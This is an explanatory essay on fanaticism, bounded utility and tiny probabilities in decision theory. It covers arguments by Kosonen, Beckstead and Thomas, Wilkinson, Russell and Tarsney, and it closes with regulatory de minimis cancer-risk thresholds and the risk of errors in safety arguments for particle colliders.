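Many utilitarians hold an additive view, on which the value of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone in it. The total could be arbitrarily large, so an additive theory with bounded utility has to make utility level off as the total grows. Kosonen proves that such a theory violates what she calls Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

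In the simplest case, a prospect is better for a woman, Alice, whenever it gives her higher expected well-being. She can have a well-being of 10 for certain, or a coin toss between 21 and 0, which averages 10.5 and is therefore better for her. The choice affects nobody else. But if society's utility is 1 − e^(−x/10), where x is total well-being, the certain 10 has an expected utility of 0.632 and the coin toss only 0.439, so the theory ranks the certain 10 higher even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

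Kosonen's second case shows that it isn't enough for Alice to be just as cautious as society, with the same curve for her own well-being. In the version below, other people have a total well-being of 50 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice gets.

| Option | Alice on heads | Alice on tails | Expected utility for Alice | Expected utility for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
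| Safe | 10 | 10 | 0.632 | 0.815 |
| Risky | 40 | 5 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

Risky is better for Alice and makes no difference to the others. Society still prefers Safe, because on heads the others' happiness has brought the total close to the limit, so Alice's gain hardly counts, while her loss on tails counts in full.

Changing Alice's attitude to risk can't prevent such conflicts. A gamble could give her an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being. If society always ranked this gamble at least as high as leaving her well-being unchanged, however happy the rest of the world was, each equal addition to total well-being would have to count at least as much as the last, and utility would have no upper limit. If society always ranked leaving her well-being unchanged at least as high as the gamble, utility would have no lower limit. So if utility has both limits, society's ranking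 must sometimes conflict with what is better for Alice, whichever option that is.

This is especially awkward for utilitarians, who often use the Pareto principle against egalitarians. The principle is also a premise of the economist John Harsanyi's best-known argument for utilitarianism, which concludes that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If there could be any number of people, that sum may have no limit.

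A defender can answer that the alternatives do no better, since Kosonen shows that ignoring small probabilities also violates the principle. She could also give up the additive view and rank populations by average well-being, which is bounded if each person's well-being is. But averaging notoriously implies that adding a few people with miserable lives can be better than adding many people whose lives are good but below average.

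### Muggings that survive a limit

An upper limit on value stops the mugger from getting the wallet just by naming a larger number, but if the limit is high enough, his offer can still be worth accepting. On the curve above, the most Pascal would give up for a probability p of the best possible outcome is about p × k happy days. If k is 30,000 and p is 10⁻¹⁶, that is about a quarter of a microsecond of happiness. If k is 10¹⁷ and p is the same, it is ten days. The mugger then gets the wallet by promising 10¹⁸ days, as he did in Bostrom's dialogue, because that promise is worth most of the maximum.

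Kosonen therefore warns that a very high limit can still lead to verdicts that seem fanatical. In the discussion *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant said that a designer could prevent the mugging by giving an agent bounded utility. Another replied that the bounds are arbitrary and that wide ones don't prevent it.

The choice of limit need not be completely arbitrary. Someone who is sure she would refuse to give up a day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any reward, however large, can infer that her limit, k, is below about 10¹⁶ days. Monton finds his probability threshold the same way. A limit also caps what she could lose to a single offer, though Kosonen notes that a mugger who keeps returning might still take everything.

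An upper limit can even create new cases in which a tiny probability decides the choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would help everyone alive if the history is true, and another would help a few people if it is false. Suppose the history has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and the total good is 40k if it is true but only k if it is false. Helping ten people in the unlikely case then adds about 100 times as much expected utility as giving the same small benefit to eight billion people in the likely one. A defender of limits could count only the good that her own choice adds, but she would then no longer be judging outcomes by how good the world is as a whole.

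She may also be unsure whether value has a limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she weighs competing theories of value by their probabilities, as expected utility theory suggests, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too. The mugger can then appeal to her credence in theories that set no limit. She could instead follow only the theory she finds most probable, but she would then have to ignore even a rival she considered almost as likely.

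## Arguments for accepting long shots

Anyone who ignores small probabilities, or puts an upper limit on value, will eventually refuse a trade that looks excellent. Some philosophers conclude that it is better to accept long shots, however unlikely they are to succeed. One of the main arguments starts with a story about the devil that Beckstead and Thomas use to show that every theory of how to compare gambles has a serious drawback.

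### The devil's trades

A dying woman has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with a probability of 0.999, and otherwise nothing. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
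|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks worth taking because it multiplies her expected number of years by 9.99. But after 50,000 trades, she has exchanged a guaranteed year for almost no chance of any extra years, and she dies that night.

There are three possible responses to the story, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unattractive.

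- Timidity: at some point she should refuse, because no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Fanaticism: the last ticket really is better than the first.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

The same choice arises whatever numbers the devil uses. Take any finite payoff x for certain and any probability p above zero. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. There is then a finite series of gambles that starts with x for certain and lowers the probability to p in small steps, with each gamble better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than x for certain. Because this holds for any x and p, fanaticism follows. Someone who rejects both timidity and fanaticism therefore has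 to give up transitivity.

A woman who ignores probabilities below one in a million accepts the first 13,808 trades and refuses the next one. If she instead has the bounded utility curve from the previous section, with k set to 30,000 days, she stops after three trades and keeps a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years.

### A raffle that saves lives

A timid person might say that even a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the loss is small and unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Someone then changes the raffle in 1,000 steps.

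| Version | Lives saved (9.9% chance) | Lives saved (0.1% chance) | Lives saved (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| After 1,000 steps | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0 |

Each step saves ten times as many lives in the more likely winning case and one fewer in the other. If every step is an improvement, the final version is better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory. The timid person must therefore deny that every step is an improvement, even though the gain is 99 times as likely as the loss of a single life. This implication is the main drawback of a limit on utility.

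### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for fanaticism about moral value without assuming that people should maximise expected value. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that distributes bed nets and save one life for certain, or she can fund research into computers made of positronium, a kind of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny probability of making infinitely many happy lives possible. If fanaticism is true, funding it can be the better choice even if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

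Many people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts the warning about bias but still rejects fanaticism. The experiments show that people make mistakes about a probability of 1%, but they don't show that ignoring a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is also a mistake.

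Wilkinson also replies to two arguments for a probability threshold. One, from Nicholas Smith, is that decision rules need a margin of error, so people may ignore probabilities below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this rule would need a margin of error too, so people could then ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

Monton argues that people live only once, but Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on so many people's decisions that some of their long shots will succeed. This reply fails, as it does for paying the mugger, if the long shots all depend on the same unlikely fact, such as positronium computers being physically possible.

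Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism is a version of the devil's trades in which the payoffs are lives saved. It assumes that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for reducing a gamble's probability by some fixed small percentage. Wilkinson admits that an opponent could deny this, so he gives further arguments.

One argument for accepting long shots relies on the principle that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same positive number shouldn't change which option is better. Wilkinson calls this Scale Independence. Suppose a woman thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving ten people for certain. She may still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹² people is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying both payoffs by ten then changes her ranking, in violation of the principle,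 because she doesn't think the same chance of saving 10¹³ people is better than saving ten for certain.

Someone who rejects fanaticism can satisfy Scale Independence by ranking every certain benefit, however small, at least as high as a one-in-a-million chance of any benefit, however large. But then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no amount of good at the lower one is better than a tiny amount at the higher one. Tail discounting has such a cut-off. Wilkinson considers this as absurd as violating Scale Independence. Fanaticism also treats a probability of zero very differently from one just above it, but he thinks this is less troubling because the impossible and the possible differ in kind.

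Wilkinson defends Scale Independence by arguing that each additional life adds the same amount of value, however many lives there already are. Someone who separates utility from value can accept this and still reject the principle.

### What happened in ancient Egypt

Philosophers have long objected that if the value of the world is people's average well-being, then whether it would be good to have a child today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives affect the average. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection when they choose between gambles.

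Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simple version, adapted from an argument by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. A donor who cares about the total number of good lives in all of history chooses between X and Y. She can't affect the past. In the example below, the world is in one of three states, and the same facts determine how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt and whether her project succeeds.

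| | State 1 (10%) | State 2 (0.1%) | State 3 (89.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives X would add | 10¹² | 0 | 0 |
| Good lives Y would add | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Good lives in ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with X | 10¹² + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with Y | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is obviously better than Y in what it would add, because it has 100 times the probability of creating a billion times as many lives. But in total, there is a 10% chance of just over 10¹² lives with X and a 10.1% chance of 1,000 lives with Y. A timid theory implies that, for some numbers like these, the slightly higher probability makes the total with Y at least as good. The donor would then have to take ancient Egypt into account, even though it contained the same number of good lives whichever project she chose.

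Even a fixed amount of good in the past can change the ranking if utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the utility of a total of x good lives, for x of zero or more, is x/(x + 10). If ancient Egypt added no good lives, saving four people for certain has a utility of 4/14, or about 0.286. A coin toss that saves ten people or nobody has an expected utility of 0.25, so saving the four is better. If ancient Egypt added 100 good lives, the coin toss is better, with an expected utility of about 0.9129 against 104/114, or about 0.9123, for the certain option. The donor therefore needs to know how many good lives ancient Egypt added before she can decide.

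### Long shots and an uncertain past

Someone can avoid that result by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Wilkinson argues that they still face a problem if they are uncertain about the past. His argument relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a gamble that gives 0, 1 or 2 with equal chances dominates one that gives 0 or 1 with equal chances. The first has a 2/3 chance of at least 1, compared with 1/2 for the second, and is the only one that can give 2. Almost everyone agrees that a gamble is better than any gamble it dominates.

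A long shot does not dominate a certain good on its own, because the certain good has a much better chance of producing something. Uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Let the safe option add v for certain and the long shot add V with a tiny probability ε, and let B be the unknown value of what happened in Egypt. Choose any target u for the total. The safe option makes the difference between missing and reaching the target only if B lies between u − v and u. The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and B lies between u − V and u. So the long shot gives at least as good a chance of reaching u if

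ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u)

The range on the left is far wider than the one on the right, which can make up for the small ε. If B is spread out enough, the condition holds for every u, and the long shot dominates the safe option. For example, a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, is wide enough if its scale is at least v/ε and V is large enough. If the safe option saves one life and the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance, the scale has to be about a million lives, which means that half the probability lies within a million lives of the middle.

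An anti-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore prefer some long shots when she is uncertain about what happened in Egypt, even though she would not prefer them if she knew.

Wilkinson finds a related objection even stronger. Suppose the woman is instead uncertain about the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, and that years of research could tell her this value. Once she knows it, Background Independence requires her to rank the two options as if it were zero, so she will not think the long shot is better, whatever the research shows. Until then, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the long shot, even though she knows that she would not prefer it after finishing the research.

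### Objections from unbounded gambles

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021, final version 2023), Russell found neither the galaxies argument nor the Indus Valley argument persuasive. He objected that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism.

The arguments about galaxies and Egypt rely on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two gambles never changes which is better, even if the background is itself a gamble. Wilkinson explains Russell's objection using two gambles on the same coin. Gamble H gives the player a St Petersburg game, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 units and so on, if the coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Gamble T gives her the game on tails and nothing on heads. H and T give the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good.

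Now suppose the background is another copy of H, with the same coin and prizes. Adding it to H doubles every prize, while adding it to T gives her a single St Petersburg game whichever way the coin lands.

| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from H with background H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Total from T with background H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

With the background added, the chances are the same except that T gives 2 units where H gives nothing. T is therefore better than H, although the two were equally good without the background. Stochastic dominance and unrestricted separability therefore contradict each other if gambles like these are possible, even without assuming fanaticism. An argument that needs both principles can't support fanaticism or any other conclusion.

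Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, shows that a principle called Anteriority also conflicts with central principles about the value of outcomes. Under Anteriority, two gambles are equally good overall if every possible person has the same welfare prospects in both.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the prizes in the table above are numbers of equally happy people on two planets. The first plan gives both planets gamble H, and the second gives one planet T and the other H. Each possible person has the same chance of existing under either plan, so by Anteriority the plans are equally good. But the second plan has a better chance of producing at least two people and the same chance of reaching each higher total.

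The Indus Valley argument also counts against fanatics. Like Lin with her choice of two St Petersburg tickets, a fanatic can know in advance that she will change her mind whatever result she learns. So this kind of inconsistency is not a reason to prefer fanaticism to its rivals. But Russell says in the paper's abstract that arguments for fanaticism can be rehabilitated in both cases.

### Limiting the argument to independent events

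In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies by weakening separability. He considers applying it only to backgrounds with finitely many possible values, as Russell had suggested. This restriction would prevent the contradiction, but decisions today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

Wilkinson prefers to apply separability only when the background is statistically independent of both options. This weaker principle doesn't apply to the contradiction, where the background was another bet on the same coin, or to the three-state table about Egypt, where Egypt's value was correlated with the success of X. But it does apply to the argument with the Cauchy distribution. Adding an independent background makes the long shot better by stochastic dominance, so the long shot must also be better without the background, and fanaticism follows.

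Wilkinson needs a reason to accept the weaker principle beyond the fact that it avoids the contradiction. He points out that once someone learns the value of an independent background, she faces the same two gambles with a constant added to every outcome. The comparison is the same whatever the value turns out to be, so he thinks her ranking of the gambles shouldn't depend on knowing it. With two St Petersburg games, by contrast, each possible result of the first game gives her a different comparison.

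The distinction is sensible, but it assumes that adding a constant never matters, which people who think utility has an upper and a lower limit deny. The weaker principle also implies more than fanaticism. Together with stochastic dominance, it implies that an option with a higher expected value is better, which leaves almost no room for caution about moral risks of any size. Someone who thinks it reasonable to save 10 lives for certain instead of taking a coin toss between saving 0 and saving 21 therefore has a reason to reject the principle. Wilkinson also doesn't prove that his principles are consistent, and says only that they are as far as he can tell.

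### Long shots that are required or optional

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses the same mathematics but doesn't assume separability. His theory uses stochastic dominance in place of expected value, and a person may choose any option that no other option dominates. If she faces the mugger with no uncertainty about the rest of the world, she may pay or refuse, because neither option dominates the other. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty, dominance alone yields most of the plausible recommendations of expected value reasoning.

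The wider a person's uncertainty about the total value of the world, the less likely a long shot can be and still be required. Suppose her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of a billion lives, and she can save one life for certain. She must instead take a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough lives, because a scale of only a million lives is sufficient to require it. But a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is optional, however many lives she could save. Although the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching an astronomically large total, saving one life gives her a better chance of reaching totals near the middle.

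Her uncertainty about the total value of the world may really be this wide, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets the universe contains. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that rational people are so uncertain that they must accept many long shots with a probability of at least one in a billion, and probably much less likely ones. Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance would therefore still have to take many gambles that look fanatical.

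This conclusion depends on the tails of the distribution. With a normal distribution, however wide, the condition fails for very low targets, so no long shot dominates a certain good. The conclusion also depends on judging options by the total value of the universe. If the person judges them only by the difference she makes, what happens on other planets is irrelevant, and many more long shots become optional.

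### Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism

A person can reject fanaticism and still accept some long shots. Tarsney (2023) distinguishes three views in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Fanatics think rationality requires people to prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain good. Anti-fanatics think rationality sometimes requires people to prefer the certain good, however large the good offered by the long shot. Permissivists think rationality requires neither preference.

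Tarsney also broadens the question, because real choices rarely involve certainty. A voter, for example, usually raises her candidate's chance of winning very slightly, from one middling probability to another. He therefore defines General Anti-Fanaticism using small shifts in probability. For a person who accepts it, there is some improvement, such as an hour of television, and some small probability p such that she always prefers adding that improvement to every possible outcome over moving a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one.

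Tarsney argues that this conflicts with three principles that are very hard to reject.

- No Best Outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
- Minimal Dominance: if one outcome is better than another, a person should prefer getting the better one for certain.
- Acyclicity: if she prefers each option in a series to the next, she should not prefer the last to the first.

(The mirror-image argument about bad outcomes replaces the first principle with No Worst Outcome, which states that there is always a worse one.)

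The proof uses a wheel with n equal sectors, where 1/n is no larger than p. The proof for a real anti-fanatic might need a million sectors, but four are enough to show the pattern. The numbers in the table count improvements over a starting outcome.

| Option | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
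| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one improvement to every sector and then removes five from a single sector. An anti-fanatic who always prefers improving every sector to shifting one sector accepts all four trades. She starts with five improvements for certain (P₀) and ends with four for certain (P₄). By Minimal Dominance she prefers P₀ to P₄, so her preferences are circular.

Bounded utility and tail discounting both avoid circular preferences, so neither can satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism. For example, if the probability of human extinction is 50%, tail discounting gives a slight reduction in that probability the same weight as ordinary expected value does. Tarsney describes another rule, quantile discounting, which does satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from the worst result to the best, and ignores a difference that affects a small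 enough share of the percentiles. This leads to circular preferences. He grants that these may be less serious than usual, because someone who ignores shifts below 10⁻¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ trades to complete a cycle.

The argument does not establish fanaticism. If a person must rank every pair of options transitively, she has to prefer the shift in probability in at least one of these trades, but bounded utility already allows that. Tarsney recommends leaving some options unranked. Someone might begin with only one preference among these options, for P₀ over P₄, then accept the first three trades and treat each choice as a commitment to rank the new option at least as high as the old one. She then has to refuse the last trade, because P₃ now ranks at least as high as P₀. She can therefore act like an anti-fanatic for a long time without suffering a certain loss, although whether she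 accepts a trade will depend on the trades she has already made.

### Games that are better than all their prizes

Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory leads to a generalised St Petersburg game, even if the theory has nothing to do with expected utility. For any prize x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is also a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. The game gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ.

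For every n, playing the game is at least as good as having only its 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, which is better than getting xₙ₋₁ for certain. The game is therefore better than every prize it could give. This violates the plausible principle that if gamble A is better than every possible outcome of gamble B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both this game, the principle implies that the game is better than itself.

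Kosonen lists vulnerability to money pumps among the objections to fanaticism. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for a game that she values more than any of its prizes, all of which are finite. When she learns which prize her ticket has won, she will give up that prize and pay a small fee for a new ticket. She will do the same when she learns what the new ticket has won. If the seller keeps making the offer, she keeps paying fees and never collects a prize.

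As with the original St Petersburg game, doubting that anyone could offer such a game doesn't help a fanatic unless she is completely certain.

### When only infinite payoffs matter

A fanatic will also find it hard to ignore infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof. For any certain finite good and any probability p above zero, fanaticism implies that a probability p of some larger finite good is better than the certain good. An infinite good is better still, so a probability p of an infinite good is also better than the certain good. The argument doesn't involve multiplying by infinity, so it also applies to people who reject the expected-value version of Pascal's wager.

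With slightly stronger assumptions, any increase in the probability of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite consideration. A fanatic might then choose all her actions by their effect on that probability, which she has almost no way of estimating. As a partial remedy, Beckstead and Thomas consider the idea that the best way to achieve an infinite good, if one is possible, may be to help humanity survive and flourish, which is also a good aim for finite reasons. A fanatic could then make fairly ordinary choices, but her reasons would still be strange. Her main reason not to smoke would be that she might live long enough for someone to discover a way to give her infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would hardly matter in itself.

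The remedy may also stop working one day. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably devote nearly everything to the search, and every failure will make them more confident that it is hopeless. But as long as they aren't completely certain, they will keep searching and never build the utopia.

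## Small probabilities in real decisions

Many ordinary decisions depend on small probabilities. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the average chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident at about 1 in 4,000 a year. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, that is about 1 in 4 million per trip. Roads have become safer since then. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* gives rough figures for several other cases.

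| Event | Rough probability | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A jet engine fails during a flight | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Airliners can land on the other engine, and pilots practise doing so |
| Crossing a road once without looking causes a serious injury | 8 in a million | Parents teach children to look both ways |
| A regulated chemical causes cancer during a person's lifetime | Often limited to 1 in a million | Regulators usually allow it |
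| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Millions of people vote, though not only for this reason |
| A car trip kills a particular person | 1 in 4 million | People wear seat belts, but they still drive |
| A giant asteroid hits the Earth in a given year | 1 in a billion | Governments pay to look for asteroids |
| Someone's action secures an astronomically good future, in some arguments | 10⁻²⁰ or less | Hardly any institution acts on such a figure |

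The decisions in this table show no single probability below which people stop acting. Governments look for asteroids to guard against an impact with odds of one in a billion a year, yet they allow chemicals that carry a much larger risk for each person. The expected harms are similar, so these policies are less inconsistent than they seem. If an impact killed all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-billion annual chance would mean eight expected deaths a year. If all 340 million Americans had a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from the same chemical, it would cause about 340 cases over their lifetimes, or four or five a year.

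Small risks also add up, as they did for the delivery company. Someone who crosses a road once a day for 80 years without looking has about a one in five chance of serious injury.

The post argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced for any risk of at least one in a million, because people routinely guard against such risks and consider it prudent. It leaves open whether a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ needs different treatment. One commenter thinks even much smaller probabilities can be safe to use if good evidence supports them. If a better government is worth $100 to each of 10 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $100 in total. With ten times as many people and a tenth of the chance, a vote is still worth $100, so there is no obvious size of electorate at which voting becomes foolish. Most claims about the far future are not supported by a comparable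 model.

### Where one in a million came from

Regulators call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to ignore. Their best-known threshold, one in a million, did not come from a theory of rational choice. Mantel and Bryan (1961) wanted to use animal tests to find doses of cancer-causing chemicals that would be virtually safe for people. They defined virtual safety as a risk of 1 in 100 million, without deriving the number from anything.

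The FDA needed such a figure because of drugs like DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to livestock. US law allowed a cancer-causing drug in animal feed only if an approved test found no residue in the meat. Since chemists keep finding ways to detect smaller traces, the agency had to decide how sensitive the test should be. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* reproduces parts of the FDA's notices. In 1973 the agency proposed Mantel and Bryan's level of risk, which it described as arbitrary but conservative. In 1977 it raised the level to one in a million, later explaining that the earlier, stricter figure had been too limiting given its small benefit to public health.

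The agency wanted to allow the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that farmers and manufacturers could keep using the drugs and additives. It struggled to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and settled on 1 in a million, the more cautious figure.

Other regulators use different figures. According to *Occupational Exposure to Formaldehyde and Cancer Risk Assessment in an Anatomy Laboratory*, the US Environmental Protection Agency aims for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. *Air Pollution in Kazakhstan and Its Health Risk Assessment* gives the World Health Organization's level for drinking water as 1 in 100,000. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, found no guideline that set a single acceptable level of risk for all US regulation and doubted whether there should be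 one.

Some laws forbid regulators to ignore a risk, however small. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960, bars the FDA from approving additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Merrill's *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) recounts that the FDA nevertheless approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics in 1986. It estimated their cancer risks at no more than 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million, and called these de minimis. A court overturned the approvals the next year because, in its view, Congress had banned such additives regardless of the size of the risk (Office of Legal Counsel, *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, 1995).

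Under the same opinion, the FDA could not say meat contained "no residue" when an approved test had found some, even if the amount posed no significant risk. Congress later relaxed the rule for pesticides. Turner (2011) argues that the Food Quality Protection Act replaced a ban on certain cancer-causing residues in processed food with a limit of one in a million for both raw and processed food.

### Can regulators ignore a risk?

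Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that de minimis thresholds should not be part of a theory of how people should choose. Their main argument is a dilemma about how many people to consider at once. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as negligible if it affects no more than 1,000 people. A country has 10,000 towns, each with 1,000 inhabitants, and a new chemical exposes everyone to this risk. Each town may ignore it, since the chance that anyone there will die is about 1 in 1,000. But across the whole country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

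Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that if a regulator tried to solve this by assessing the risk for the whole country, it would have to consider everyone the chemical might affect in future and all the other chemicals that people might introduce. No real regulator can do that, so the threshold would no longer save any effort.

Ignoring a small risk can also make a worse option look as good as a better one, as it did with the asteroid missile. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition.

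Other ways to set the threshold also have problems. One way is to ignore risks no greater than those that occur naturally, but radon occurs naturally and is dangerous. Another is to ignore harm that scientists could never detect. Suppose a chemical raises the death rate from a disease by half a percentage point. The extra deaths are obvious if almost nobody dies of the disease otherwise, but may be impossible to detect if 10% of people do, even though the chemical kills the same number in both cases.

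Terje Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to their defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

The objection is strong against a regulator who treats a risk as zero, but weaker against one who estimates the harm and decides to allow it. Lundgren and Stefánsson themselves distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A regulator can calculate that a limit of one in a million permits about 340 cancers among Americans alive today, judge that preventing them would cost too much, and use the limit as shorthand for that judgment. The FDA seems closer to this second kind of regulator, since its reasons for choosing its number included keeping useful drugs available. But its language was sometimes less careful. *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited* quotes the FDA's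 view that a one-in-a-million risk from a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee was "so small as to be effectively no risk".

### When the calculation may be wrong

A threshold is also hard to apply if the calculated probability is unreliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

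P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Her overall probability should be

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

Her estimate is about 1,000 times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a million would let her ignore the report's estimate but not her own.

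Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to produce 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

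The formula makes little difference to ordinary risks. If a report gives a 10% chance of disaster, adding one in a million hardly changes it. The formula could also lower an estimate extremely close to 1.

### A collider and the end of the world

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could turn the Earth into a different kind of matter. One group of physicists put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars.

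Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. The table multiplies this 0.3% by possible values for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Added probability of disaster | Compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 times as large |
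| 1 in a million | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 times as large |
| 1 in a billion | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Negligible |

The result therefore depends mostly on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. An error in an argument for the collider's safety only removes one reason for thinking it safe. A disaster would still require strangelets to exist and to have several unusual properties.

This argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The case supports both halves of the analysis, since experts had missed an important mistake but fixing it revealed no danger.

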